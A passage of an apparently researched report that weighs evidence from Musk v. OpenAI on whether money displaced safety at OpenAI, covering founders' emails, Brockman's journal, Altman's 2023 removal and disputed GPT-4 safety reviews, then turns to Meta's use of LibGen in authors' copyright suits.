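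In a July 2017 email, which OpenAI published in December 2024, Sutskever told Musk and Brockman there was reason to believe that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". His immediate request was to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year.

Sutskever also wrote that to build "safe AGI" OpenAI needed the best results each year, more processors, more staff and an overwhelming hardware advantage. He did not list safety research. In the same email he predicted that OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a model, by the end of August. Six months later Brockman wrote that OpenAI was on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years. The founders may have written so little about trading safety against speed because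 they expected to solve safety fairly quickly. If so, they misjudged how long it would take rather than knowingly accepting a risk.

### Equity, board seats and a withheld gift

According to Brockman's note of a meeting in July 2017, Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. In August OpenAI's software beat leading players at the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that it was time for the next step. The four then spent about six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company.

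In Exhibit 152, from late August, Zilis passed on Brockman and Sutskever's remaining questions. They hoped to raise well over $100 million at the start, because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much. Their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that nobody would have absolute control of AGI. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start a company.

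Around the same time, in Exhibit 662, the manager of Musk's family office, Jared Birchall, told Musk that he had held back OpenAI's usual quarterly gift of $5 million. He asked whether to keep holding it, and Musk said yes. OpenAI wrote in a March 2024 post that Musk withheld funding in the middle of the negotiations, and that the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations. At his deposition, Musk said he stopped the gifts because he had started to suspect in 2017 that his co-founders were swindling him. Whichever account is right, OpenAI faced financial pressure even as a nonprofit, because it depended on one donor who was also bargaining for control.

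Exhibit 153, a table of proposed shareholdings from September, gives Musk 51.2% of the new company and Altman, Sutskever and Brockman about 11% each. Birchall described it as Sutskever and Brockman's proposal, although Zilis had told Brockman that Musk would hardly budge from a stake of 50% to 60%. Sutskever also suggested three board seats for Musk and one for each of the others, enough for the three of them to block him. In Exhibit 686, Musk asked for a fourth seat, which would have given him four of seven. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people.

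On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman backed out. In Exhibit 158 they told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", regardless of his current intentions. They also questioned Altman's motives, because they could not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes Musk and Altman as rivals for that job.

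In the full email, included in OpenAI's December 2024 post, they also admitted that they had "allowed the idea of financial return" two or three years away "to drive our decisions". They wrote that this was why they had not pressed Musk about control, and compared their attitude to that of AI experts who dismiss safety.

This email is the closest the founding emails come to evidence of a trade-off between money and safety. Two people involved in the decision wrote at the time that the prospect of money had kept them from raising a danger they took seriously. They then raised it anyway and lost the deal. But the danger was one person's power over AGI, so the email is weak evidence of how OpenAI would later weigh a model's test results against a launch date. They were also writing to the man they were negotiating with, which gave them a reason to stress principle.

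Musk replied within minutes in Exhibit 157, telling them to leave or continue as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. He wrote that otherwise he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". He had already stopped the quarterly payments the month before. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

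### Brockman's journal

Brockman was more candid in his private journal. In September 2017 he wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics". That month, he and Sutskever wrote to Musk that they would happily give up equity to work with him.

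Fortune (2026) called the journal Musk's most damaging exhibit. The article explained that a donor who dislikes what a charity does with his money generally has no remedy except to stop giving, unless someone lied to him when he gave. Musk's lawyers therefore concentrated on whether the founders had been honest with him about OpenAI's structure, and they needed the journal as evidence.

Brockman was asked about the $1 billion at his deposition. He said that pursuing the mission had been the primary consideration and his own reward a secondary one, but conceded that the reward "definitely mattered". On 4 May 2026 he told the jury that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). He said he wrote the entry at "a fork in the road", when the choice was between ceding control to Musk and raising capital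 without him. The court dates the entry to September 2017. Sherwood News, which reported the "fork in the road" remark, gives August 2018, but that fits less well because Musk had left OpenAI's board by February 2018.

OpenAI's published defence of the journal covers the November 2017 entries but, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, does not address the $1 billion line. In OpenAI's longer extract, Brockman's remark that a promise to stay a nonprofit could prove "a lie" comes just before a line that begins "statement must be, right now we have these concerns". By OpenAI's account, Musk was demanding that the founders "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and agreeing not to quit for a time, and they did not accept because Brockman thought it would be deceptive to do so and then change course.

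The extra line helps Brockman. It reads like someone working out what he could honestly say, and in his notes of the later meeting with Musk he recorded saying only that they wanted more results and wanted to raise funds in the nonprofit. But in the fuller text he also predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". Gonzalez Rogers held that a jury could read the notes as evidence of an intent to deceive. The verdict was that Musk had sued too late, so it did not settle whether there was such an intent.

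### January 2018: competing with Google

Musk wrote on 31 January 2018 that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The exchange, Exhibit 749, includes an argument by Andrej Karpathy, a researcher Musk had hired from OpenAI to work at Tesla the previous summer. Karpathy wrote that OpenAI was burning cash and that its funding model could not reach the scale needed to compete with Google, a company worth $800 billion. He expected that becoming a for-profit would probably attract investment, but said that building a product would "steal focus" from research and that investors might push OpenAI in the wrong directions. He thought the most promising option was to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman and said Karpathy was right.

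Both men worked for Tesla, so their conclusion deserves some suspicion. Karpathy's warning about investors is more valuable as evidence because it went against an option that others at OpenAI favoured, and he gave it before OpenAI had taken any investors' money.

Brockman's reply that day argued for expanding OpenAI. He reported an "appetite for donations" among the people he had approached and a "very large appetite for investments". He also called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool. He said keeping it meant trying to remain a nonprofit and putting more effort into safety, since "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." OpenAI, he added, was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. Brockman was writing to a donor he wanted to keep. He planned to grow OpenAI from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, but he named no budget for safety and didn't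 specify how many people would work on it.

### What the founders raised and what they thought they needed

Musk's lawyers put his cash gifts to OpenAI at more than $44 million in their November 2024 complaint, according to Entrepreneur. At the summary-judgment stage, the judge treated a figure of about $38 million as undisputed. Musk had written on social media in March 2023 that he had given roughly $100 million.

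| Amount | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About $38 million | Musk's gifts, 2016 to 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent | The judge's January 2026 ruling (FindLaw) |
| Under $45 million | Musk's gifts | OpenAI's March 2024 post (OpenAI) |
| More than $90 million | Gifts from other donors | The same post |
| About $133.2 million | All charitable contributions, 2016 to 2020 | OpenAI's court motion, citing its tax filings (OpenAI) |
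| At most $150 million | Money needed for 2018 | Brockman's journal, November 2017 (OpenAI) |
| Under $10 billion | Hardware needed to reach AGI | Sutskever's email, July 2017 (OpenAI) |
| "Billions per year" | Money needed to compete with Google | Musk's email, December 2018 (OpenAI) |

The donation totals agree reasonably well. If Musk gave $38 million, he supplied about 29% of the $133.2 million. His share was much larger at the beginning. Birchall counted $31.4 million from Musk in 2016 and 2017 (Exhibit 646), and OpenAI's tax returns show total revenue of about $46 million for those two years. That puts Musk's share at 68%, close to the 70% of cash contributions he claimed in November 2017, according to Brockman's notes. The match is rough because some of Musk's money reached OpenAI through other organisations.

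OpenAI described those gifts differently depending on what it was arguing. In its March 2024 post, it credited the money to Musk. In its October 2025 motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) argued that he "did not make any cash donations to OpenAI", because the money had passed through Y Combinator's nonprofit arm and charitable funds. The judge did not accept that this route prevented Musk from suing.

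By early 2016, OpenAI was planning on about a tenth of the $1 billion it had announced at its founding. The working plan, in Exhibit 71, was $20 million a year from Musk, $10 million from Altman and $5 million from others, for a total of $105 million over three years. OpenAI eventually collected about 13% of the announced sum in donations. In its counterclaims of April 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that Musk had "pledged $1 billion in donations", but in 2015 he had written that OpenAI should announce a commitment of that size to avoid sounding "hopeless", and that he would cover whatever others did not provide.

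OpenAI now says its founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. The emails it has published support a need for billions in total, but the annual figure comes from Musk in December 2018. Brockman's estimate for 2018 was no more than $150 million, and he added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". Even $150 million was more than four times OpenAI's revenue for 2017, so donations were already falling short of the plan. But the shortage of billions was still a forecast in December 2018, when Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two more years, even with aggressive growth.

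### Did money displace the mission, or did the mission need money?

Musk's lawyers argued that the founders abandoned a charity to get rich. Brockman's journal partly supports this claim, as does the admission he and Sutskever made about financial returns. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wondered in March 2018 whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that its researchers could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

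OpenAI says that AGI needed more capital than donors would provide. The order of events fits this account, since Sutskever sent his hardware estimate before the negotiations over equity began. Musk and Karpathy, who were pressing for a merger with Tesla, also agreed that OpenAI needed far more money. Sincerely believing this could lead people to set up a for-profit company even if they didn't care about wealth.

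The two explanations differ on whether the founders would have chosen a nonprofit if someone had offered enough money. OpenAI's own post contains a partial answer in Brockman's entry of 6 November 2017, which ends with a ranked list of options. A public benefit corporation with suitable control came first, and a "non-profit w/ lots of funding" came second. If lack of capital had been the only problem, the well-funded nonprofit should have ranked at least as high, so Brockman must have seen some other advantage in the for-profit.

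That advantage was not necessarily his own fortune. He wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing recruits almost entirely over pay, and shares would help to hire them. He may also have ranked the well-funded nonprofit lower because he doubted it was achievable. One hint that it might have been is in Exhibit 159, where Zilis reported Altman saying that Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disliked the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Her report is secondhand and gives no amount.

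Both motives were probably at work. The founders thought they needed far more capital, and at least one also wanted to be very rich. Brockman accepted this under oath. The evidence does not show that they gave up any safety measure for the sake of capital or personal wealth. Karpathy's remark about investors suggests that a for-profit structure might weaken a lab's caution later, but evidence of that would have to come from later decisions.

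### What became of the second key

The exhibits that The Verge lists do not show whether OpenAI ever adopted Altman's bylaw on dangerous releases. OpenAI's 2025 motion quotes the purpose clause the company filed in December 2015, which promises public benefit and open-source technology "when applicable" but no safety board. By April 2020 the company had replaced the open-source wording with a promise to distribute the technology.

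Altman had planned to keep researchers' rewards apart from their products, but in 2019 OpenAI moved its staff into the new for-profit subsidiary, where employees could earn a capped return and their wealth could therefore depend on what they built. OpenAI instead offered protection through its terms for investors. The term sheet Altman sent Musk in August 2018, Exhibit 236, gives the mission precedence over any obligation to make a profit and advises investors to treat their money as something like a donation. Altman told Musk he would probably take no equity, so that he would be "completely unconflicted".

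Some kind of safety board existed later. Tasha McCauley, a former director, confirmed in her deposition that a test version of GPT-4 was released in India without the joint safety board's review. It is unclear whether that board was connected to the "second key" of 2015.

OpenAI first sold access to a model in June 2020, so the emails of 2015 to 2018 do not show how its leaders handled a safety team that wanted to delay a launch, paying customers who might leave or test results that would be convenient to overlook. Musk left the board in 2018, and investors had put in billions of dollars by the time ChatGPT became a business. Brockman gave up nothing in January 2018 by refusing to join a race that might "destroy the world". Only documents from the years when OpenAI had products and rivals could show whether he and Altman kept to that refusal.

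## Later evidence in Musk v. OpenAI: the board, model releases and the verdict

By the end of 2022 OpenAI had investors, paying customers and a product, ChatGPT, that rivals were hurrying to match. The evidence from Musk's lawsuit about these years is mostly text messages and sworn testimony. Much of it is about whether Altman's colleagues could believe what he told them, with little about safety.

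### What Microsoft's money bought

In August 2016 Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million donation of computing power, and the two discussed moving from Amazon to Microsoft. Musk would accept the gift only if the donor kept it out of its marketing, according to The Verge's list of exhibits. By September 2020 Microsoft was an investor with an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model. Musk complained on social media that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

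Altman defended the deal in a text to Musk the next month (Exhibit 105). He wrote that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft seemed the best way to get the money "with the least compromise". He explained that Microsoft had received a copy of GPT-3 for its own products, but that OpenAI could still release its work itself. The compromise he described was about who could use the model, and he didn't mention how carefully OpenAI would test it.

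In October 2022 Musk wrote that he was "disturbed" by OpenAI's $20 billion valuation and called it "a bait and switch". Altman replied that "this feels bad" but that OpenAI had seen no alternative to its capped-profit structure, given the capital it needed (Exhibit 296). Altman was placating an angry former donor in both exchanges, so they are better evidence of how he justified the deal than of how he weighed it in private. The exhibits that The Verge had listed by 1 May 2026 include no draft or email in which Microsoft asks for faster releases or OpenAI agrees to them.

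Musk's lawyers paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour as an expert witness on nonprofits. He testified that OpenAI's nonprofit gave up significant value in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion, without properly assessing what it got in return. One of Microsoft's lawyers answered that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer said it could have had more money, Piedmont Exedra reported. This exchange was about the price the nonprofit received, not whether investors made OpenAI less careful.

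Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, addressed that second question more directly. On cross-examination she agreed that commercial AI products needed huge amounts of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Altman's case for taking Microsoft's money depends on the opposite view. If Campbell is right, OpenAI could have turned down some of the money and pursued its mission on a smaller scale. Her answer was an opinion, though, and no one can check it against a cheaper plan that OpenAI costed and rejected.

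### Two documents from the autumn of 2022

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, wrote a list of complaints about Altman's management, dated 30 September 2022, and apparently gave it to him. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, quotes her description of OpenAI's approach as "do-everything and do it fast". She also wrote that the goal people cited most was $100 million in revenue, and that to Altman "it didn't matter how" OpenAI reached it.

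This is one of the few documents from the case in which a senior executive describes pressure for revenue as it happened. She was writing to the man she was criticising, so she had some reason to be accurate about his views. But she complained that constant changes of priority caused chaos, and she did not name a safety measure that the revenue target had displaced.

The following day Altman emailed the board about releasing an open model, one that anyone can download and run. In the paragraph of the email that Willison (2026) quotes, Altman wanted a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that would run on consumer hardware, and wanted to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI was a start-up that published its models openly. Altman wrote that a release would help put other developers off publishing models of comparable strength, and would make it harder for new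 projects to raise money.

Altman's reference to funding is easier to explain as an attempt to protect OpenAI's lead than as a concern for safety. In the quoted paragraph he did not discuss misuse or testing. One possible safety argument is that fewer well-funded labs might mean less of a race. But publishing a model to stop others from publishing similar ones still gives the public the same abilities, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

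The email is therefore good evidence that competition influenced what OpenAI considered releasing and when, but weaker evidence that OpenAI accepted more risk. Customers had been able to use GPT-3 through OpenAI's servers for two years, so its abilities were familiar, and OpenAI did not release an open language model until August 2025. Altman also told the directors they would discuss the plan at their next meeting, so on this occasion he was keeping them informed.

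### The removal of Altman

Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before November 2023. In his October 2025 deposition, he said this had not been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* published online contains only 27 of at least 353 pages.

The three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, asked Sutskever for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. He sent them a 52-page memo in a form that would disappear, because he feared a leak. He kept it from the full board because he thought that if Altman found out about the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". On the first page, Sutskever wrote that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and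 set them against each other. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati.

On 16 November Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Murati soon began working to bring him back. Early on Monday 20 November she texted him, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad," and told him she hoped Microsoft's Nadella could help undo the decision. Toner later testified that Murati had waited to see how the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind", as Field reported.

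Over the same weekend, the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy with the idea and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. He did not know which side had approached the other. The talks were very brief and ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, also asked him about Toner's connections to people close to Anthropic, which suggests OpenAI wanted to cast doubt on the directors' motives.

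Sutskever also described a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. If his memory is accurate, at least one director was prepared to lose a company that investors valued in the tens of billions of dollars. Murati's texts to Altman from that weekend fit this account. She told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi".

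The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out. Nadella offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, and more than 750 employees threatened to accept in a letter that Murati signed first and Sutskever also signed. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Sutskever testified that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

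The testimony does not establish whether employees brought Altman back to protect their shares or for other reasons. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried to pursue the question with Sutskever, who said he had not been worried about losing his equity. Sutskever's lawyer told him not to say what it was worth. The employees wrote that the board had undermined OpenAI's mission, and Murati told Nadella she was afraid of losing researchers to "Demis or Elon". Protecting shares, defending the mission and keeping researchers were all reasons to support Altman's return.

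### Complaints about candour

The former directors' testimony about why they acted mainly concerned honesty. McCauley cited resistance to oversight, lies, and the worries of senior executives. Toner described a pattern of deceit, manipulation of the board's processes and problems with management. Murati stood by her criticisms but called them "completely management related". In another part of her recorded testimony, quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, she spoke of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

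Eddy's questions show what several parts of Sutskever's memo covered. One was about a model's review by OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal body that examines models before release. The others were about executives whom Altman had allegedly played off against each other, retaliation against Murati for her feedback, and conflicting promises about how the company would be run. Most of this concerns Altman's conduct as a manager and has no direct connection to safety.

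Candour still matters for safety because directors who meet only occasionally rely on the chief executive to tell them what the company is doing. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but worked only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. On her account, the board removed Altman because it could no longer trust him to tell it about risks. That is a serious failure of oversight even if he never chose revenue over a particular safety measure.

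Musk's lawyers also had their own reason to focus on honesty, since their case was about broken promises. They used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), and Molo returned to Altman's 2023 removal in his closing argument. A lawyer investigating how OpenAI tests its models would have asked the same witnesses very different questions.

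Some press accounts went further than the testimony. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* calls the release of GPT-4 in India one of the red flags that led the board to fire Altman, but the directors mostly gave broader reasons in court. A smaller discrepancy concerns Sutskever. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he testified at trial to collecting evidence for about a year. In his deposition, he said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and that the directors had asked him for the screenshots after some discussions.

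### Two disputed safety reviews

In the India case, the test version of GPT-4 reached users through Microsoft's Bing search engine, TechCrunch reported. McCauley said this version had skipped OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft. Campbell told the jury that the model itself posed little risk, but she objected to the company bypassing its own process. In response, OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI. That may well be true, but it does not explain why the review was missed.

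Two former insiders therefore support the claim that OpenAI and Microsoft skipped a safety step, and nobody denied it in the reported testimony. The testimony does not establish who approved the test, whether anyone was in a hurry, or what a review would have found. If Microsoft acted without asking OpenAI, the episode is better evidence of how much control OpenAI had over its partner than of OpenAI's willingness to take risks.

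The second dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. In a video deposition, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, as she understood it, she answered "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined as OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026), she then made sure the model went through the board.

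Peters does not name the model, but *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that The New Yorker identified it as GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever's deposition supports this, because Eddy asked him about "the Turbo matter" while discussing a part of his memo headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the deployment safety board).

Under cross-examination, Sutskever said that the screenshots in that part of the memo all came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He also did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review: "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." The memo and Murati's testimony are therefore one source on this point, although someone who read only the memo would take its heading as the chief scientist's own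 finding. Sutskever insisted that he had learned no facts that changed his view, only "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Murati had first-hand knowledge of both conversations, which makes her the better witness. Her evidence also undercuts the strongest version of the charge. Molo asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. Schizer said no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But if Murati is right, the review took place, and Schizer's answer rested on a false assumption. Readers of the day's coverage could easily have mistaken that assumption for a fact.

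The remaining evidence is one executive's sworn testimony that Altman gave her false information that could have led OpenAI to skip a review. Peters's opening line, that he lied to her "about the safety standards" for the model, is broader than that testimony. Altman might have misunderstood Kwon, and Murati called the difference between the two men a "misalignment". Kwon's record of what he told Altman would help to settle whether Altman misunderstood him. In her reported answers, Murati also gave no reason why Altman would have wanted to avoid the board, so the link to speed or money is a plausible guess.

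### Safety staff and the former employees' brief

Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, which studied the risks of very capable AI and how to reduce them. She testified that the company became less focused on research and more on products while she was there. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded both her team and the superalignment team. It offered their members a chance to find other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue her work, and she left. She thought OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve without that work.

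The loss of two specialist teams is evidence about resources, but it does not show the size of any cut, since OpenAI may have moved some of the work elsewhere. Measuring the change would require figures for the staff and computing power devoted to safety before and after, and Campbell's reported testimony includes neither.

She and eleven other former employees had already filed an amicus brief in April 2025, an argument submitted by people who are not parties to a lawsuit. They opposed OpenAI's plan at the time to free its business from the nonprofit's control, arguing that this would violate OpenAI's mission. They also wrote that OpenAI's leaders had used the nonprofit structure to recruit staff and had assured them that the structure was critical.

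The brief is useful because former OpenAI employees wrote it, and they were not competing with the company in the way Musk was. It is still advocacy, and briefs are not subject to cross-examination. Campbell signed it and later testified for Musk's side, so the brief and his testimony should not count as wholly separate sources. OpenAI later dropped the plan the brief opposed, and the brief does not address whether the nonprofit's control has ever delayed a release.

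### The witnesses' interests

Musk stood to gain commercially from winning the suit, since a victory could have held back a competitor of xAI. In February 2025, during the suit, he asked Meta's Mark Zuckerberg whether he would join a bid for OpenAI's intellectual property (Exhibit 1156). OpenAI argued in its counterclaims that the bid was a sham and that the lawsuit was part of a campaign to harm the company.

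In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk also tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, as Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that when Savitt asked whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, Musk said it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had the same risk. This concession is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Musk could hardly have answered otherwise without damaging his own case.

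Musk's motives don't make Murati's testimony false or change what Altman wrote in 2022, but they gave his lawyers little reason to compare OpenAI's testing with testing at other labs, including xAI.

The other witnesses had interests as well. Murati and Sutskever both run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. Sutskever also still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. This gave him a financial reason to play down the memo, but he did not take back its conclusion, though he conceded its weaknesses.

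### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026, after 11 days of trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have rejected its finding, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

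OpenAI argued in its defence that any harm to Musk had happened before certain dates, which The American Bazaar gives as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021 for the three claims. The first two dates are exactly three and two years before Musk filed his federal suit, and the third is three years before he amended it. Musk probably hurt his case on this point by calling OpenAI "captured by Microsoft" in September 2020, almost a year before the earliest date.

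The jurors answered questions only about timing on the verdict form, The Decoder (2026) reported. They did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust or enriched themselves unjustly, so the verdict does not establish whether money had overridden OpenAI's mission. It supports neither Musk's later claim that the only question was when they stole a charity nor any suggestion that the jury cleared them.

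Even a full verdict would have left much of this unresolved. Eddy argued in closing that no evidence showed Musk had attached conditions to his gifts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Jurors could have agreed with her and still believed that OpenAI tested its models carelessly. They could also have found that the founders betrayed a charity without deciding whether any model was unsafe.

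Musk announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, calling the outcome a "calendar technicality". In mid-June, The Next Web (2026) still described the appeal as one his lawyers had said they would file. The notice of appeal in MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) is from a different case.

An appeal would be unlikely to succeed. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that the date the time limit expired was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings supported by substantial evidence. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said such rulings can be appealed only in very rare circumstances. If Musk won the appeal, the Ninth Circuit could send the case back for a decision on the questions the jury never reached.

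## What copyright suits show about risks taken to save time and money

Lawyers for authors and publishers have much more reason than Musk's lawyers had to ask how an AI company weighs a known hazard against a deadline, because under copyright law it matters why a company copied a book and who approved the copying.

Authors who sue for copyright infringement in the US have a financial reason to seek proof of what a company's staff knew. An author who wins can usually claim between $750 and $30,000 per work, but up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, meaning that the company knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility.

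The other reason is fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. To argue about the market, both sides collect evidence on what licences would have cost and whether the company tried to buy them. The judges in the two California cases below decided that lost fees for AI training licences do not count against fair use, but the evidence was already in the record by then.

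### Meta and LibGen

Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, are suing Meta for training its Llama language models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his June 2025 ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Meta's researchers wanted books because they are long, consistent and mostly well written. One employee said it was "really important for us to get books data ASAP".

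Meta first tried to buy licences, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on them. But individual authors generally held the rights, and no organisation sold them collectively. Some publishers apparently did not reply, and only one proposed a price.

In October 2022 Meta downloaded Library Genesis, or LibGen, a "shadow library" that offers books for free whether or not they are under copyright. Meta planned to test whether training on the books helped and, if so, to license them or similar ones. In spring 2023, after failing to get licences and "following escalation to CEO Mark Zuckerberg", it decided to train on the LibGen copies. Its staff confirmed that LibGen held most of the books some publishers could have licensed, and Meta then dropped the negotiations.

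Chhabria drew this account from exhibits and depositions, and no jury has tested it. His phrase about Zuckerberg gives the order of events but not what Zuckerberg was told or how he responded.

The authors' lawyers have quoted blunter messages. An engineer wrote that torrenting from a corporate laptop "doesn't feel right". A product manager called LibGen essential for reaching state-of-the-art scores. According to a memo, the AI team had approval to use LibGen after an escalation to "MZ". An engineering director warned that licensing even a single book would weaken Meta's fair use argument. If that warning influenced the decision, Meta gave up on licences partly to protect its legal position, not only because they were slow and expensive to get. Chhabria did not mention this motive in his account of the licensing talks.

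Staff named other risks besides liability. In January 2025, Chhabria refused to seal some of these papers and quoted an employee's warning that press coverage of LibGen could weaken Meta's negotiating position with regulators. He concluded that Meta wanted secrecy to avoid bad publicity.

Meta chose to download the files by torrenting, in which a computer collects pieces of a file from other users and, by default, uploads pieces to them in return. A Meta engineer wrote a script to stop the uploading of finished files, but apparently it did not stop uploading during a download. The plaintiffs allege, but have not yet proven, that Meta left that uploading on because turning it off would have slowed its downloads. If they are right, Meta accepted a legal risk purely for speed.

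Chhabria ruled for Meta on copying books to train Llama. He wrote that such copying would be illegal in many circumstances, but that these authors had made the wrong arguments and had almost no evidence that Llama would flood the market with competing books. He thought Meta's possible bad faith did not affect the result. The authors have since asked him for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

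The claim about uploading is still pending and has led to the most probing discovery orders. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that Meta admitted in early 2025 to holding back relevant documents until after the discovery deadline. In September 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to hand over the command histories of every server it had used for torrenting.

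In October he went further, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). Meta must name each person who made or approved the decision to obtain a shadow library containing the plaintiff's works, and each person who approved torrenting. It must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it deleted on or about 13 July 2023, days after the authors filed their suit on 7 July. The timing looks bad for Meta, but it does not show who ordered the deletion or why. A similar order about the launch of GPT-4o would answer much of what outsiders want to know about it, although the answers would go first to the plaintiffs, not the public.

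The first trial in this group of cases, over a suit brought by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, is due on 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). Judge Chhabria took on three more authors' suits in late October, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026).

### Anthropic's two ways of getting books

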